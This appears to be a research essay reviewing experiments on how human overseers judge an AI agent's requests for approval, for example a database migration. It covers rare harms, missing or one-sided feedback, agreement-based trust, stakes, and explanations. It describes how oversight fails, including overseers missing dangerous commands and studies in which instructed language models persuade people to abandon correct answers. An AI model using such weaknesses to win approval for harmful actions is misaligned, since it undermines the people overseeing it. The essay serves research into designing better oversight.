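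Approving a command differs from searching an image because the overseer has to work out what the command would do, and can read a dangerous command without recognizing the danger. So the size of the low-prevalence effect may not carry over from image search to command approval, even if the change in threshold does.

### When rarity changes what AI advice does

A study in radiology shows how the share of critical cases can distort a test of AI advice. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, took mammograms of 758 women from routine screening in Sweden, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists read them again, in pairs, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it:

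| | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, where cancer was rare | 61% | 98% |
| Study without AI, half of the cases cancers | 81% | 67% |
| Study with AI, half of the cases cancers | 75% | 86% |

With AI, the radiologists caught fewer cancers and gave fewer false alarms. Of the 174 readings they changed, 168 went from suspecting cancer to clearing the woman, and in 57 of those 168, the woman had cancer. The AI's settings came from ordinary screening, so it flagged cancer less often than radiologists who had got used to seeing it in half the cases.

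In ordinary screening, the same AI might have the opposite effect. The AI alone flagged 69% of the cancers, slightly more than the 64% that the original radiologists flagged in their first readings, and both cleared 96% of the healthy women. If the AI's advice moved radiologists' decisions closer to its own, they would catch a few more cancers. This is an inference, and the original radiologists had earlier images and medical histories that the study radiologists lacked. But if it holds, an experiment in which half of the requests are harmful could get even the direction of an effect wrong.

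Answering before seeing the AI's advice seems to help with rare dangers too. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, had people search mammograms for rare cancers with computer markings. They missed fewer cancers, and gave no more false alarms, when they searched before seeing the markings than when the markings appeared with the image. Few people chose to see the markings when they were optional, so a button that reveals the AI's advice may go unused.

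*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce. According to Caruso and colleagues, one method that has worked is to insert short bursts of trials in which targets are common and people learn at once whether they were right. People remain more willing to report a target after the burst ends. A company could mix harmless test requests into an agent's real ones for the same purpose, but this can't help an overseer who gets only one request.

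### How a long series could mislead about a first query

An average over a long series could overstate how readily an overseer would accept a first wrong recommendation. In the biography study, the fitted trend averaged about 7 percentage points above its starting level over the single session. An overseer with one request also has no backlog and has not watched the agent be right ten times in a row.

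The average could also be too low, because participants who see the AI fail in every fourth or fifth case learn to expect errors, while an overseer with one request has had no such warning. The scarcity effect, in which people rely more on advice they seldom see, would also make the average too low, at least without time pressure.

Which error is larger probably depends on the overseer's history. Someone who has never worked with an agent may be suspicious of it and read every line. An engineer who has approved thousands of the same agent's commands may read less carefully, especially if the migration request appears in the same window with the same two buttons. That engineer isn't effectively making a single-shot decision, even if the agent has never asked about a migration before. The 5% refusal rate late in a session may therefore be a better guide than the 17% rate near its start.

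Results averaged over a series of cases could also overestimate or underestimate the effect of explanations on a single decision. By the twentieth case, some participants have learned how to use an explanation and others have stopped reading it, and the average includes both groups. On a first query, the explanation may be most of what the overseer knows about the agent, so it could help or mislead the overseer more than it would in any series.

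Researchers could learn something about single decisions from data they already have. If an experiment showed its cases in random order, they could analyze each participant's first scored decision separately. With 300 participants and a quarter of the AI's recommendations wrong, about 75 people would have seen a wrong one first. That is too few to detect a modest effect of explanations, and most of them would have already done some practice cases. But their first answers would still be closer to a real first query than an average over the whole series.

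## Deciding without ever learning whether the choice was right

Outcome feedback can be absent, late or limited to one of the two choices. With *no feedback*, an overseer never learns how any decision turned out. With *delayed feedback*, the overseer makes other decisions before learning the outcome. With *one-sided feedback*, the overseer sees what happens after one choice but not after the other. For example, an engineer who refuses a migration never sees what it would have done.

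Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give a familiar example of one-sided feedback, in which a college never sees how an applicant it rejected would have done. Similarly, an overseer who rejects an agent's action usually never sees how it would have turned out. Human overseers probably face one-sided feedback more often than the complete absence of feedback that some of the formal models assume for the agent's payoffs.

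### How a cautious overseer stays wrong

Suppose an agent sends an engineer 100 requests a year to edit files outside its project folder. Approving a harmful request leads to 20 hours of repairs. Refusing any request means someone has to spend an hour doing the job by hand. Refusing therefore saves time only if more than one request in 20 is harmful. Only 2% are, but the engineer believes that 20% are and refuses them all. This leads to 100 hours of work a year, while approving them all would have led to 40.

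Nothing the engineer sees will correct that belief, because the harmless requests never run. No files go missing after a refusal, so the engineer may even conclude that the policy is working.

A colleague who makes the opposite error finds out much sooner. If they believe that 2% of requests are harmful when 20% are, and approve them all, the chance of at least one accident in the first ten approvals is 89%. One-sided feedback therefore corrects too much trust faster than too much caution, as long as the harm is visible.

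The cautious engineer could test their belief by approving some requests at random. If 20% of requests were harmful, the chance of 20 harmless approvals in a row would be about 1%, so such a run would be strong evidence against the belief. But an overseer who gets two requests a year would need ten years to make 20 approvals, and nobody should approve deleting a customer database as an experiment. Running refused actions on a copy of the data would be safer, but it would reveal only harms that also occur on a copy.

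One-sided feedback also distorts how a company would judge its explanations. If a new style of explanation makes overseers refuse more often, there will be fewer accidents, and the harmless requests they refused will not appear in any record. The new style will look like an improvement even if overseers have become no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Judging an agent by how often it agrees

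People who never learn the outcomes need some other way to judge an AI system. Lu and Yin tested whether people judge it by how often it agrees with answers they are confident in. In three experiments, people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. They answered alone, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer.

The first experiment had 301 participants, who never learned whether they or the model were right. They began with 20 cases on which most people in a pilot study had confidently given the same answer. The majority answer was right on 14 and wrong on six. Lu and Yin built three models that were also each right on 14 cases but agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of the 20. Participants then worked through ten harder cases, on which all three models made identical predictions.

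On those ten cases, people followed the model more if it had agreed with them more before, whether its predictions were right or wrong. They also rated the model as more accurate if it had agreed with them more, although all three models were equally accurate. People relied least on the model that had agreed with them least, even though it could have helped them most. It was right on all six cases that most people had confidently got wrong.

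In the second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. People then relied more on the more accurate model, and how often the model had agreed with them earlier no longer had a clear effect. An overseer who can't see the outcomes of their own decisions might therefore benefit from a record of the model's accuracy that someone else has compiled.

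Such a record doesn't always change much. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, with suggestions from an AI. They told about half of the participants that the AI was right roughly 76% of the time. This group combined the AI's suggestions with their own views in much the same way as the others did. Afterwards, the two groups gave nearly the same average estimate of the AI's accuracy, 68% and 67%. Lu and Yin compared a poor record with a good one, whereas the figure Kovach and colleagues gave was not far from what people already assumed.

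Lu and Yin's third experiment, with 402 people, varied how sure people were in the cases where they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing on a case where they felt sure made people rely on the model less, but only if they had also felt sure in the cases where they agreed. If they had mostly agreed on cases where they were unsure, disagreeing on a case where they felt sure had no clear effect. This suggests that overseers who feel out of their depth may ignore a warning sign they notice. The finding is based on 308 of the participants, because Lu and Yin had to exclude the rest to make the groups comparable.

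### Why agreement fails when the agent knows more

Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give a formula that shows the problem. If a person is right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, then on yes-or-no questions

chance that they agree = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*).

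Suppose the engineer judges 70% of migrations correctly. An agent that is right 60% of the time will agree with the engineer in 54% of cases, and one that is right 80% of the time will agree in 62%. The engineer would need about 150 cases to tell those two rates apart with reasonable confidence. An agent that is always right will agree in 70% of cases, so an engineer who treats agreement as accuracy will think it is no better than they are. They will count each disagreement as the agent's mistake even though it was their own.

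If the engineer is only guessing, *a* is 0.5 and the engineer and the agent agree half the time however good the agent is, so agreement carries no information. The engineer is likely to be close to guessing on deference queries, because an agent asks about cases that are hard to judge.

Shared errors make agreement an even worse guide to whether the agent is right. An agent that makes exactly the engineer's mistakes will agree with the engineer every time but be right only 70% of the time. This could easily happen with the migration, because both may rely on the same out-of-date trial run. Unlike Lu and Yin's participants, the engineer also sees the proposal before forming a view, so the proposal itself will cause some of the agreement.

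People can judge an agent better by giving more weight to cases where they are sure of the answer. If the engineer is right in 95% of those cases, an agent with 60% accuracy will agree with the engineer in 59% of them and a perfect agent in 95%, a difference that is easy to notice. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people can also learn about advisers without feedback on each answer. They asked 46 people to judge which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four simulated advisers who were right 60% or 80% of the time. Participants who got no feedback on single answers were still influenced more by the better advisers, and there was no reliable difference between them and participants who got that feedback.

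But those participants received about 100 pieces of advice from each adviser, and the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' own. An overseer who answers only rare queries has neither advantage. An agent's accuracy on cases where the engineer feels sure may also be weak evidence of its accuracy on the cases it asks about.

### Assistants that are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of feedback. Students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Students could change their own answer after each discussion. In the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the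 fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each discussion. In the second, 128 students got no feedback. Both experiments used a question the student was unsure about for the last discussion, and the model's answer to it was right for about half of the students. The third experiment, with 420 students, used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model was always wrong. The table gives the share of students who ended up with the model's answer in the last discussion:

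| | Model right in all four earlier discussions | Right in half | Wrong in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

With feedback, students followed the model less if it had been wrong before. Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students may have differed in other ways. In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern.

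Feedback also had a drawback. When the model was wrong after being right four times, 67% of students who had received feedback gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. With about 50 students in each group, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback protects people from an adviser that is often wrong, but it can make them more likely to accept a good adviser's rare error, which is the one an overseer most needs to catch.

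The third experiment also tested advice without reasons by showing some students only a message stating the supposedly correct answer. Among those who got no feedback, 19% followed the final wrong message if the earlier messages had been right, and 16% if they had been wrong. Discussion was therefore two to three times as effective at making students give up a correct answer. A discussion with a model that is trying to persuade involves more persuasion than a three-sentence explanation, but the result shows how much harm fluent reasons can do when people have no outcomes to compare them with.

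Students without feedback noticed some errors. In the first four discussions of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But resisting a wrong argument did not make them trust the model less in the last discussion. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

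A fourth experiment compared the model with human advisers. In the first discussion, before either had a track record, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and human advisers persuaded 50%. This is evidence against the idea that overseers will be wary of an agent they have never worked with.

Jones and colleagues removed the cue that people might have used, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Pescetelli and Yeung. Every model agreed with the student in exactly two of the first four discussions, whether it was always right or always wrong, so students could not tell from agreement which kind they had. Four discussions are also far fewer than 100 pieces of advice. The students earned nothing for correct answers, and people with more to lose might have been more careful.

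### Feedback compared with explanations

An explanation might partly make up for the absence of feedback. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 1,511 people in total, that varied both explanations and feedback. Participants estimated how likely two speed-daters were to want a second date, then saw the estimate of a model with about 79% accuracy and could revise their own. Some saw no explanation, some saw a chart of which facts affected the model's estimates in general, and others saw a chart of which facts affected its estimate for that couple. In three of the six conditions, participants also learned the real outcome after each case.

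Feedback increased the weight people gave to advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had smaller, unreliable effects. Feedback also reduced people's errors, but only by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, where the change could be due to chance. Neither type of explanation clearly reduced errors.

Feedback increased people's trust in the model, but they gained less than that would suggest because they overreacted to the feedback. The share of revisions that went past the model's estimate rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. When people followed the model and learned that their own first estimate had been better, they trusted the model less on later cases and often went against it. A model with 79% accuracy is wrong in about one case in five, so a single failure is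 weak evidence of how reliable it is.

The design of Ahn and colleagues can also test whether an explanation works differently when people never learn the outcome. They found no sign of this, but their estimates don't rule out a moderate difference. Weight of advice doesn't show whether explanations led people to accept more of the model's errors, and a bar chart is very different from a persuasive conversation. An experiment that gave written reasons for right and wrong recommendations, with and without feedback, would come closer to a deference query.

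### Feedback that people do not use

Even immediate feedback may not change people's beliefs about an AI. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, people saw whether the AI had been right and then reported how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, their estimate didn't change.

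When people changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy, the change was on average close to what a standard statistical rule would give. They were more likely to change it when the result surprised them. People who never changed their estimate ended up an average of 30 percentage points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 for the others.

Someone can learn from a result and still report the same figure. Suppose a person thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen ten earlier results. Under the rule that Biswas and colleagues use, one more success should raise the figure only to 82%, a change many people would not bother to enter. One failure should lower it to 73%, so rounding is a less likely explanation if the figure stays at 80% after a failure.

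Learning should be even harder when the outcome comes late. Jones and colleagues point out that a failed job application has many possible causes besides bad advice. Similarly, if the customer database slows down three months after the migration, the engineer has to work out which of many changes was responsible.

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with a naval battle game. Players divided five aircraft between attack and defence, with one AI adviser for each, and made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes. The final score depended on the whole series of decisions, but much more on when players sent aircraft to defend than on when they attacked.

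After a bad game, players often attacked later in the next one but kept the same approach to defence. They were correcting a decision that had contributed little to the loss. Parakh and Feigh attribute this to delayed feedback, but they analyzed only 26 players and had no comparison group with immediate feedback. The screen also showed a running score, so players had some information before the end. Still, the experiment illustrates how an overseer could respond to a late failure by distrusting the wrong agent or adding a check in the wrong place.

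### Many experiments already withhold feedback

Laboratory studies don't always tell people whether they were right. Lu and Yin gave no feedback in two of their three experiments, and Ahn and colleagues withheld it in three of their six conditions. Participants in the photograph study by Kovach and colleagues judged 160 faces without seeing results during the task. Other studies give feedback during practice but withhold it in the main task, as Swaroop and colleagues did with the alien puzzles.

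Even a few practice cases with feedback may shape how far people trust the AI before a study's main task begins. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, four rounds of feedback were enough to separate students who had encountered a good model from those who had encountered a bad one, by 67% to 21%.

The photograph study suggests that people improve little through practice without feedback. Participants' accuracy showed no clear trend over the 160 rounds. Their final answers were right 66% of the time, while the AI was right 76% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it. Without feedback, they had no way to find out that the AI was more accurate than they were.

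These studies still differ from a real deference query without feedback. Participants know that a correct answer exists, and in many studies they can earn a bonus for giving it. An overseer may know that nobody will ever check a refusal, but that a wrong approval might be discovered. This gives the overseer a reason to refuse that is unrelated to whether the action is harmful.

### What it takes to become skilled

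Psychologists have long disagreed about whether to trust experts' intuition. Daniel Kahneman, who studied its errors, and Gary Klein, who studied its successes among firefighters and others, tried to settle the matter in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. People can feel sure of a judgment even when neither condition holds, so their confidence is a poor reason to trust it.

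For a migration, the engineer probably meets the first condition, because a recent backup and a trial run on current data make a safe result more likely, and databases behave much the same from month to month. The engineer may also meet the second, because someone who has carried out 200 migrations by hand has seen how nearly all of them ended.

To judge the agent itself, the engineer would need to know how its explanations read when it is wrong, and could learn this only from many explanations with known outcomes. Two requests a year are too few, and refused requests have no outcome. When a company replaces the model behind an agent, the agent may also make different errors, and phrases that used to accompany its mistakes may no longer do so.

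An explanation is therefore most useful to this engineer if it turns a question about the agent into a question about the database. The engineer already has the skills to assess "The copy dates from this morning, and here is the log", but has had no chance to learn how much to trust the agent when it says "I am fairly confident that this is safe".

An overseer who has never done the work by hand may have neither skill. The company could have them practice on old migrations with known results, including some that went wrong. It could also ask them to judge requests that it had refused and later tested on a copy. These tests would show how some refused requests would have turned out, which ordinary experience does not.

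## High stakes and what a laboratory can put in their place

The stakes of a deference query are what the overseer or others would lose from a wrong decision. They include how large the loss is, who bears it, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the overseer will have to answer for it. An experiment can reproduce some of these without the others. In the migration case, a wrong approval might lose the company 999 hours of work. The engineer may bear little of that loss, a good backup would make most of it recoverable, and a manager may or may not ask the engineer for an explanation.

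### The threshold for blocking

The size of a loss matters in comparison with the cost of the opposite mistake. Let *H* be the cost of approving a harmful action, *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one, and *p* the probability that the action is harmful. On average, approving costs *p* × *H* and blocking costs (1 − *p*) × *B*, so the overseer should block when

*p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

If a wrong block wastes 1 hour and a wrong approval wastes 999 hours, the threshold is a risk of 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. An engineer who is 99% sure that the migration is safe should still refuse it, because a 1% risk is ten times the threshold.

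The formula also gives the better default action when nobody answers in time. If one migration in 50 is harmful and the damage takes 200 hours to repair, letting a migration proceed is better only if wrongly blocking one wastes more than about four hours.

An overseer's threshold for blocking can differ from the company's. Suppose a wrong block creates 4 hours of extra work and a wrong approval creates 200 hours of repairs, which gives the company a threshold of about 2%. If the engineer has to do all the extra work but only 10 hours of the repairs, the engineer's threshold is 4 ÷ 14, or 29%. Fear of blame can lower that threshold, because a wrong approval is more likely to be discovered than a wrong block.

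The engineer can usually reverse a block easily by approving the migration the next day, so *B* is often just the loss from the delay. The formula also assumes that losses add up and that later gains can make up for them. These assumptions fail when a loss makes later gains impossible, which is why Plaut and colleagues have their agent maximise a product of survival chances.

### What an explanation has to change

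A study that scores accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, which puts the threshold at 50%. Suppose half of the requests are harmful and people can only guess which, so they get 50% right. An explanation then sorts the requests into two equal groups, one 80% harmful and the other 20%. People who block the riskier group and approve the other get 80% right. At a threshold of 0.1%, however, they should block both groups, so the explanation changes no decision. The same would be true if only 2% of requests were harmful, because the explanation would put the risk of each request at either 7.5% or 0.5%, both still above the threshold.

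An explanation can also be valuable at the 0.1% threshold but look useless in the study. Suppose 20 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and an explanation sorts all the requests into two equal groups, with 1 harmful request in the first and 19 in the second. If both kinds of error are equally bad, people should approve everything with or without the explanation, and they will be right 99.8% of the time. If blocking a harmless request loses 1 hour and approving a harmful one loses 999, people without the explanation should block everything, which loses 9,980 hours. With the explanation, they can approve the first group, where the risk is only 0.02%, and block the second, which loses 5,980 hours in total.

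To lower the risk that a migration is harmful from 2% to below 0.1%, an explanation must provide evidence that is about 20 times as likely to appear if the migration is harmless as if it is harmful. A trial run that finishes without errors is evidence that strong only if trial runs expose more than 95% of harmful migrations.

### Bonuses that leave the threshold alone

Most researchers who want to create stakes pay for correct answers. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI. Researchers paid bonuses in 52 of them and usually set the amounts by rule of thumb. Some added penalties, for example by paying 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducting 2 cents for a wrong one. Only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how the payments might have affected the results. Kaur and colleagues question whether bonuses and penalties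 create higher stakes at all.

A bigger bonus doesn't change the threshold if a wrong approval and a wrong block still cost the participant the same amount. The threshold is 50% whether each error costs $1 or $100. Reproducing a threshold of 0.1% requires unequal penalties, but they can be small. For example, a participant could lose 1 cent for a wrong block and $9.99 for a wrong approval.

### Spotting fake reviews under pressure

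Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested how money and time limits interact with explanations. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task on which people do little better than chance (about 55%). Each person judged 24 reviews alone, then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and could change their answer. Three payment rules applied to eight reviews each:

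- **Baseline:** $0.50 for every correct answer.
- **Payment pressure:** the same bonus, but a loss of $0.80 for every wrong answer.
- **Time pressure:** $0.50 for a correct answer, but only within 30 seconds.

One group saw no explanation, another saw highlights on the words that had influenced the verdict, and a third saw reasons written by ChatGPT, which could produce reasons for either verdict.

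Haduong and Smith measured accuracy and two kinds of good reliance, here called the *correction rate* and the *keeping rate*. The correction rate is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they had been wrong and it was right. The keeping rate is how often they kept their own answer when they had been right and the AI was wrong.

| Explanation | Effect of payment pressure | Effect of time pressure |
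|---|---|---|
| None | Keeping rate fell by 6%, correction rate barely changed | Keeping rate fell, correction rate barely changed |
| Highlighted words | Correction rate rose, keeping rate stayed the same | Both fell |
| Written reasons | Correction rate fell by 5%, keeping rate by 8% | Both fell significantly |

At baseline, written reasons improved both rates, but pressure cancelled that benefit, so an experiment without pressure would have made them look more helpful than they were under pressure. Written reasons still gave the highest overall accuracy.

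The payment results are less certain than the time results. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts under each rule and would have judged about two of those reviews correctly at first, so the keeping rate is based on very few answers per person. Payment pressure made people take 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the final one, with little change in accuracy. Losses were also limited because Haduong and Smith topped up the pay of anyone who fell below the promised hourly wage. A mistake cost the same in either direction, so the threshold was 50% throughout.

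### Paying people to think for themselves

A payment can also target the effort of thinking. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a model in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out their own. Let *a* be the AI's chance of being right, *h* the person's chance, *e* the cost of the effort, *R* the reward for a right answer and *F* the penalty for a wrong one. A person who cares only about the payoff accepts the AI's answer when

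*a* ≥ *h* − *e* ÷ (*R* + *F*).

If a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort of solving a case alone is worth 1 penny, people gain by accepting the AI's answer even when they would be up to 17 percentage points more accurate alone. If a right answer earned £6, that margin would shrink to less than 0.2 points. So if people overrely on the AI only to save effort, high stakes should almost eliminate overreliance. When stakes are low, a bonus for solving a case correctly without the AI can remove the incentive to accept a less accurate answer. The bonus needed is *e* ÷ *h*, where *e* is the value of the effort and *h* is the person's chance of being right alone.

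Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third group earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had solved the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

The bonuses strongly changed what people chose. The first group accepted the AI's answer outright in 50.5% of cases, the second in 13.0% and the third in 19.9%. But accuracy hardly changed (64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%). On images that people usually judge better than the AI does, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as significant using a weighted test, but in an ordinary comparison of groups of 60, differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

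Some participants also gamed the bonus by choosing to solve an image and then entering the AI's answer. Answers that matched the AI's after participants chose to solve the image themselves made up 45.4% with the bonus for every image and 17.3% with no bonus, though some participants must have reached the same answer honestly. An engineer paid extra for "independent review" could likewise open the log, ignore it and approve.

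A company would also need to know which decisions were correct before it could pay such a bonus. Holstein and colleagues note that this is harder when outcomes appear only after a long delay. If a migration is refused, the outcome never appears.

### When a larger bonus helps

Tests of the prediction that higher stakes reduce overreliance have had mixed results. In a further maze experiment by Vasconcelos et al., 114 people solved hard mazes with AI advice, earning 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied less when they could earn 50 cents. Highlighting the AI's path through the maze reduced overreliance by more than the higher pay did.

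Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite with 52 people who diagnosed an invented bone disease in virtual creatures. An AI advised them on 40 pictures and was wrong on 12. For some participants the disease was mild, and they would lose part of a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. For the others it was life-threatening and needed invasive treatment, and they would lose part of a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. The second group took longer to decide but accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses, and was no more accurate overall.

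In Johnson's estimates, people who took longer were much more likely to keep a correct first answer when stakes were low, but taking longer made almost no difference when stakes were high. This supports a weaker claim than Johnson's conclusion that under high stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought.

It is also unclear whether the story made the decisions feel more important. Both groups rated the task's importance at a median of 5 out of 5. The story made both mistakes more serious, since a missed disease could kill and a false alarm meant invasive treatment, so it gave participants no clear reason to favor one answer over the other.

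The two tasks may differ because anyone who traces a maze's path far enough finds out whether it reaches the exit, while looking longer at an ambiguous picture may only increase doubt. Johnson suggests that this doubt led people to defer to the AI. A migration with a readable log is more like the maze.

Small stakes also did little to make people admit that they didn't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, choosing questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. The experiment closest to a deference query had 853 participants, and those given AI advice saw it without asking for it. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Among people who saw AI advice, these payments raised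 the share of questions declined from 1% to 7%. People without advice declined 35% even when no money was at stake.

People who saw the advice and had money at stake were right 14% of the time. On these averages, they lost more than 6 cents per question, while declining every question would have cost them nothing. Marcoccia and colleagues also found that stakes made people ask for advice less often when seeing it was optional.

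The largest improvement came from paying people for correct answers and telling them whether they were right, which is impossible when decisions are never scored. Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI that was sometimes wrong. When people earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right, they rejected 42% of the wrong answers they had asked the AI for, compared with 20% without payments or feedback. Since the payments and feedback always came together, it is unclear whether money alone would have helped.

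### What happens when the payments are very large

How people decide when a few cents or pounds are at stake may reveal little about how they would make a decision that could ruin a company. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested much larger payments on 1,236 students in Nairobi, though without AI advice. The standard bonus was $1.30 and the high one was $130, more than the median student's monthly income.

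The high bonus made people spend about 40% more time on the questions, but it significantly improved performance on only one of six tasks, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The share of correct answers on those puzzles rose from 38% to 48%. The researchers suggest that extra effort helps people resist a hasty answer but doesn't give them a method they lack.

Another task resembles applying the 0.1% threshold, because people had to combine a low base rate with new evidence. For example, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Only 11% of responses to questions like this were close to the correct answer, most of the rest were too high, and a bonus a hundred times larger made no detectable difference. When Enke and colleagues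 gave the same information as counts of people, with a diagram, 26% were close. An agent that reports "3 of the last 1,000 migrations like this one failed" may therefore help an overseer more than higher stakes do.

Very large payments can even make people perform worse. *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) reports experiments in India and the United States. According to a working-paper version, 87 residents of a rural Indian town played six games of memory, skill and puzzle-solving for up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. People in rural India spent about 495 rupees a month at the time. The players reached the top performance level in 26% of games with the smallest payments, 22% with the middle ones and 6% with the largest.

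At MIT, Ariely and colleagues offered 24 students up to $30 or up to $300 for two four-minute tasks. The larger sum made them better at alternately pressing two keys but worse at finding pairs of numbers that add up to 10.

Enke and colleagues found no such decline, possibly because their participants had more time than they needed. Several tasks in the other experiments had strict time limits or required a steady hand. If time pressure explains the difference, large stakes would do the most harm when a deference query is also urgent, but neither team varied stakes and time together.

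### Role-play, professionals and reviewers

Each substitute reproduces a different part of real stakes:

| Substitute | Size of the loss | Who bears it | Can anyone undo it? | Is the overseer responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus or penalty | Usually a few dollars | The participant | The money is gone, but the participant is rarely worse off than before | Only for their own pay |
| Role-play | As large as the story makes it | Imaginary people | No, within the story | Only within the story |
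| Professionals with test cases | None | Nobody | Nothing to undo | Only through habits from work |
| A reviewer who questions decisions | Embarrassment or reputation | The participant | Not easily | Yes |

Ethics limits the real losses that researchers can impose. Johnson paid everyone the full £4.50 in the end, whatever their accuracy. Role-play can represent an irreversible loss to other people, which a bonus cannot, but participants know that nobody will be hurt. Even the cadets and officers in the drone experiment knew this about the simulated attacks.

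Professionals know the consequences of mistakes and formed their habits where those consequences are real. But they are expensive to recruit, and they have nothing at stake in a test case unless they believe it is real. Evans and colleagues came closest to creating that belief when they mixed test mammograms into radiologists' normal workload, which gave the radiologists reason to treat every image as a patient's. Mixing harmless test requests into an agent's real ones could work the same way.

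There is less evidence on accountability. In a third experiment by Ariely and colleagues, 39 people in Chicago solved word puzzles for the same pay, sometimes privately and sometimes in front of the group. They solved an average of 1.16 out of three puzzles in private and 0.67 in public. But being watched during a task is different from having to justify a decision afterwards, and the experiment involved no AI advice. Haduong and Smith describe a study by Gazit and colleagues (2023) in which managers who felt the pressure of responsibility relied on AI less appropriately. That study asked managers what they would do and didn't observe their actual decisions.

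A reviewer's effect on participants probably depends on which decisions the reviewer asks about. An experimenter could tell one group that they will have to defend every harmful approval in an interview, and another group that they will have to defend unnecessary refusals too. If an explanation reduced harmful approvals only in the first group, it might just have given nervous participants another reason to refuse.

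## What a valid study would have to reproduce

Researchers compare explanations so that someone can choose one for real deference queries. The best explanation may depend on the deadline, how rare harmful requests are, the stakes, and whether overseers learn the outcome, so a comparison made without those conditions could favour the wrong one. A study therefore has to reproduce each condition unless there is good reason to think that leaving it out won't change the choice.

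A good objection to this is that a company choosing between two explanations only needs to know which is better. Suppose volunteers in a quiet laboratory refuse 60% of harmful requests with explanation A and 45% with explanation B, while tired engineers refuse 20% and 12%. The laboratory figures are far too high, but they lead to the right choice. If rankings usually carry over from the laboratory to real work, cheap studies are good enough.

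### Whether the best explanation stays the best

Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, collected 217 comparisons between laboratory and field results. Laboratory results about people at work predicted field results most reliably, while effects from social psychology most often changed direction. Approving an agent's requests is work, which supports the objection. But small effects change direction more easily than large ones, according to a summary of the paper in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, and explanations often have small effects.

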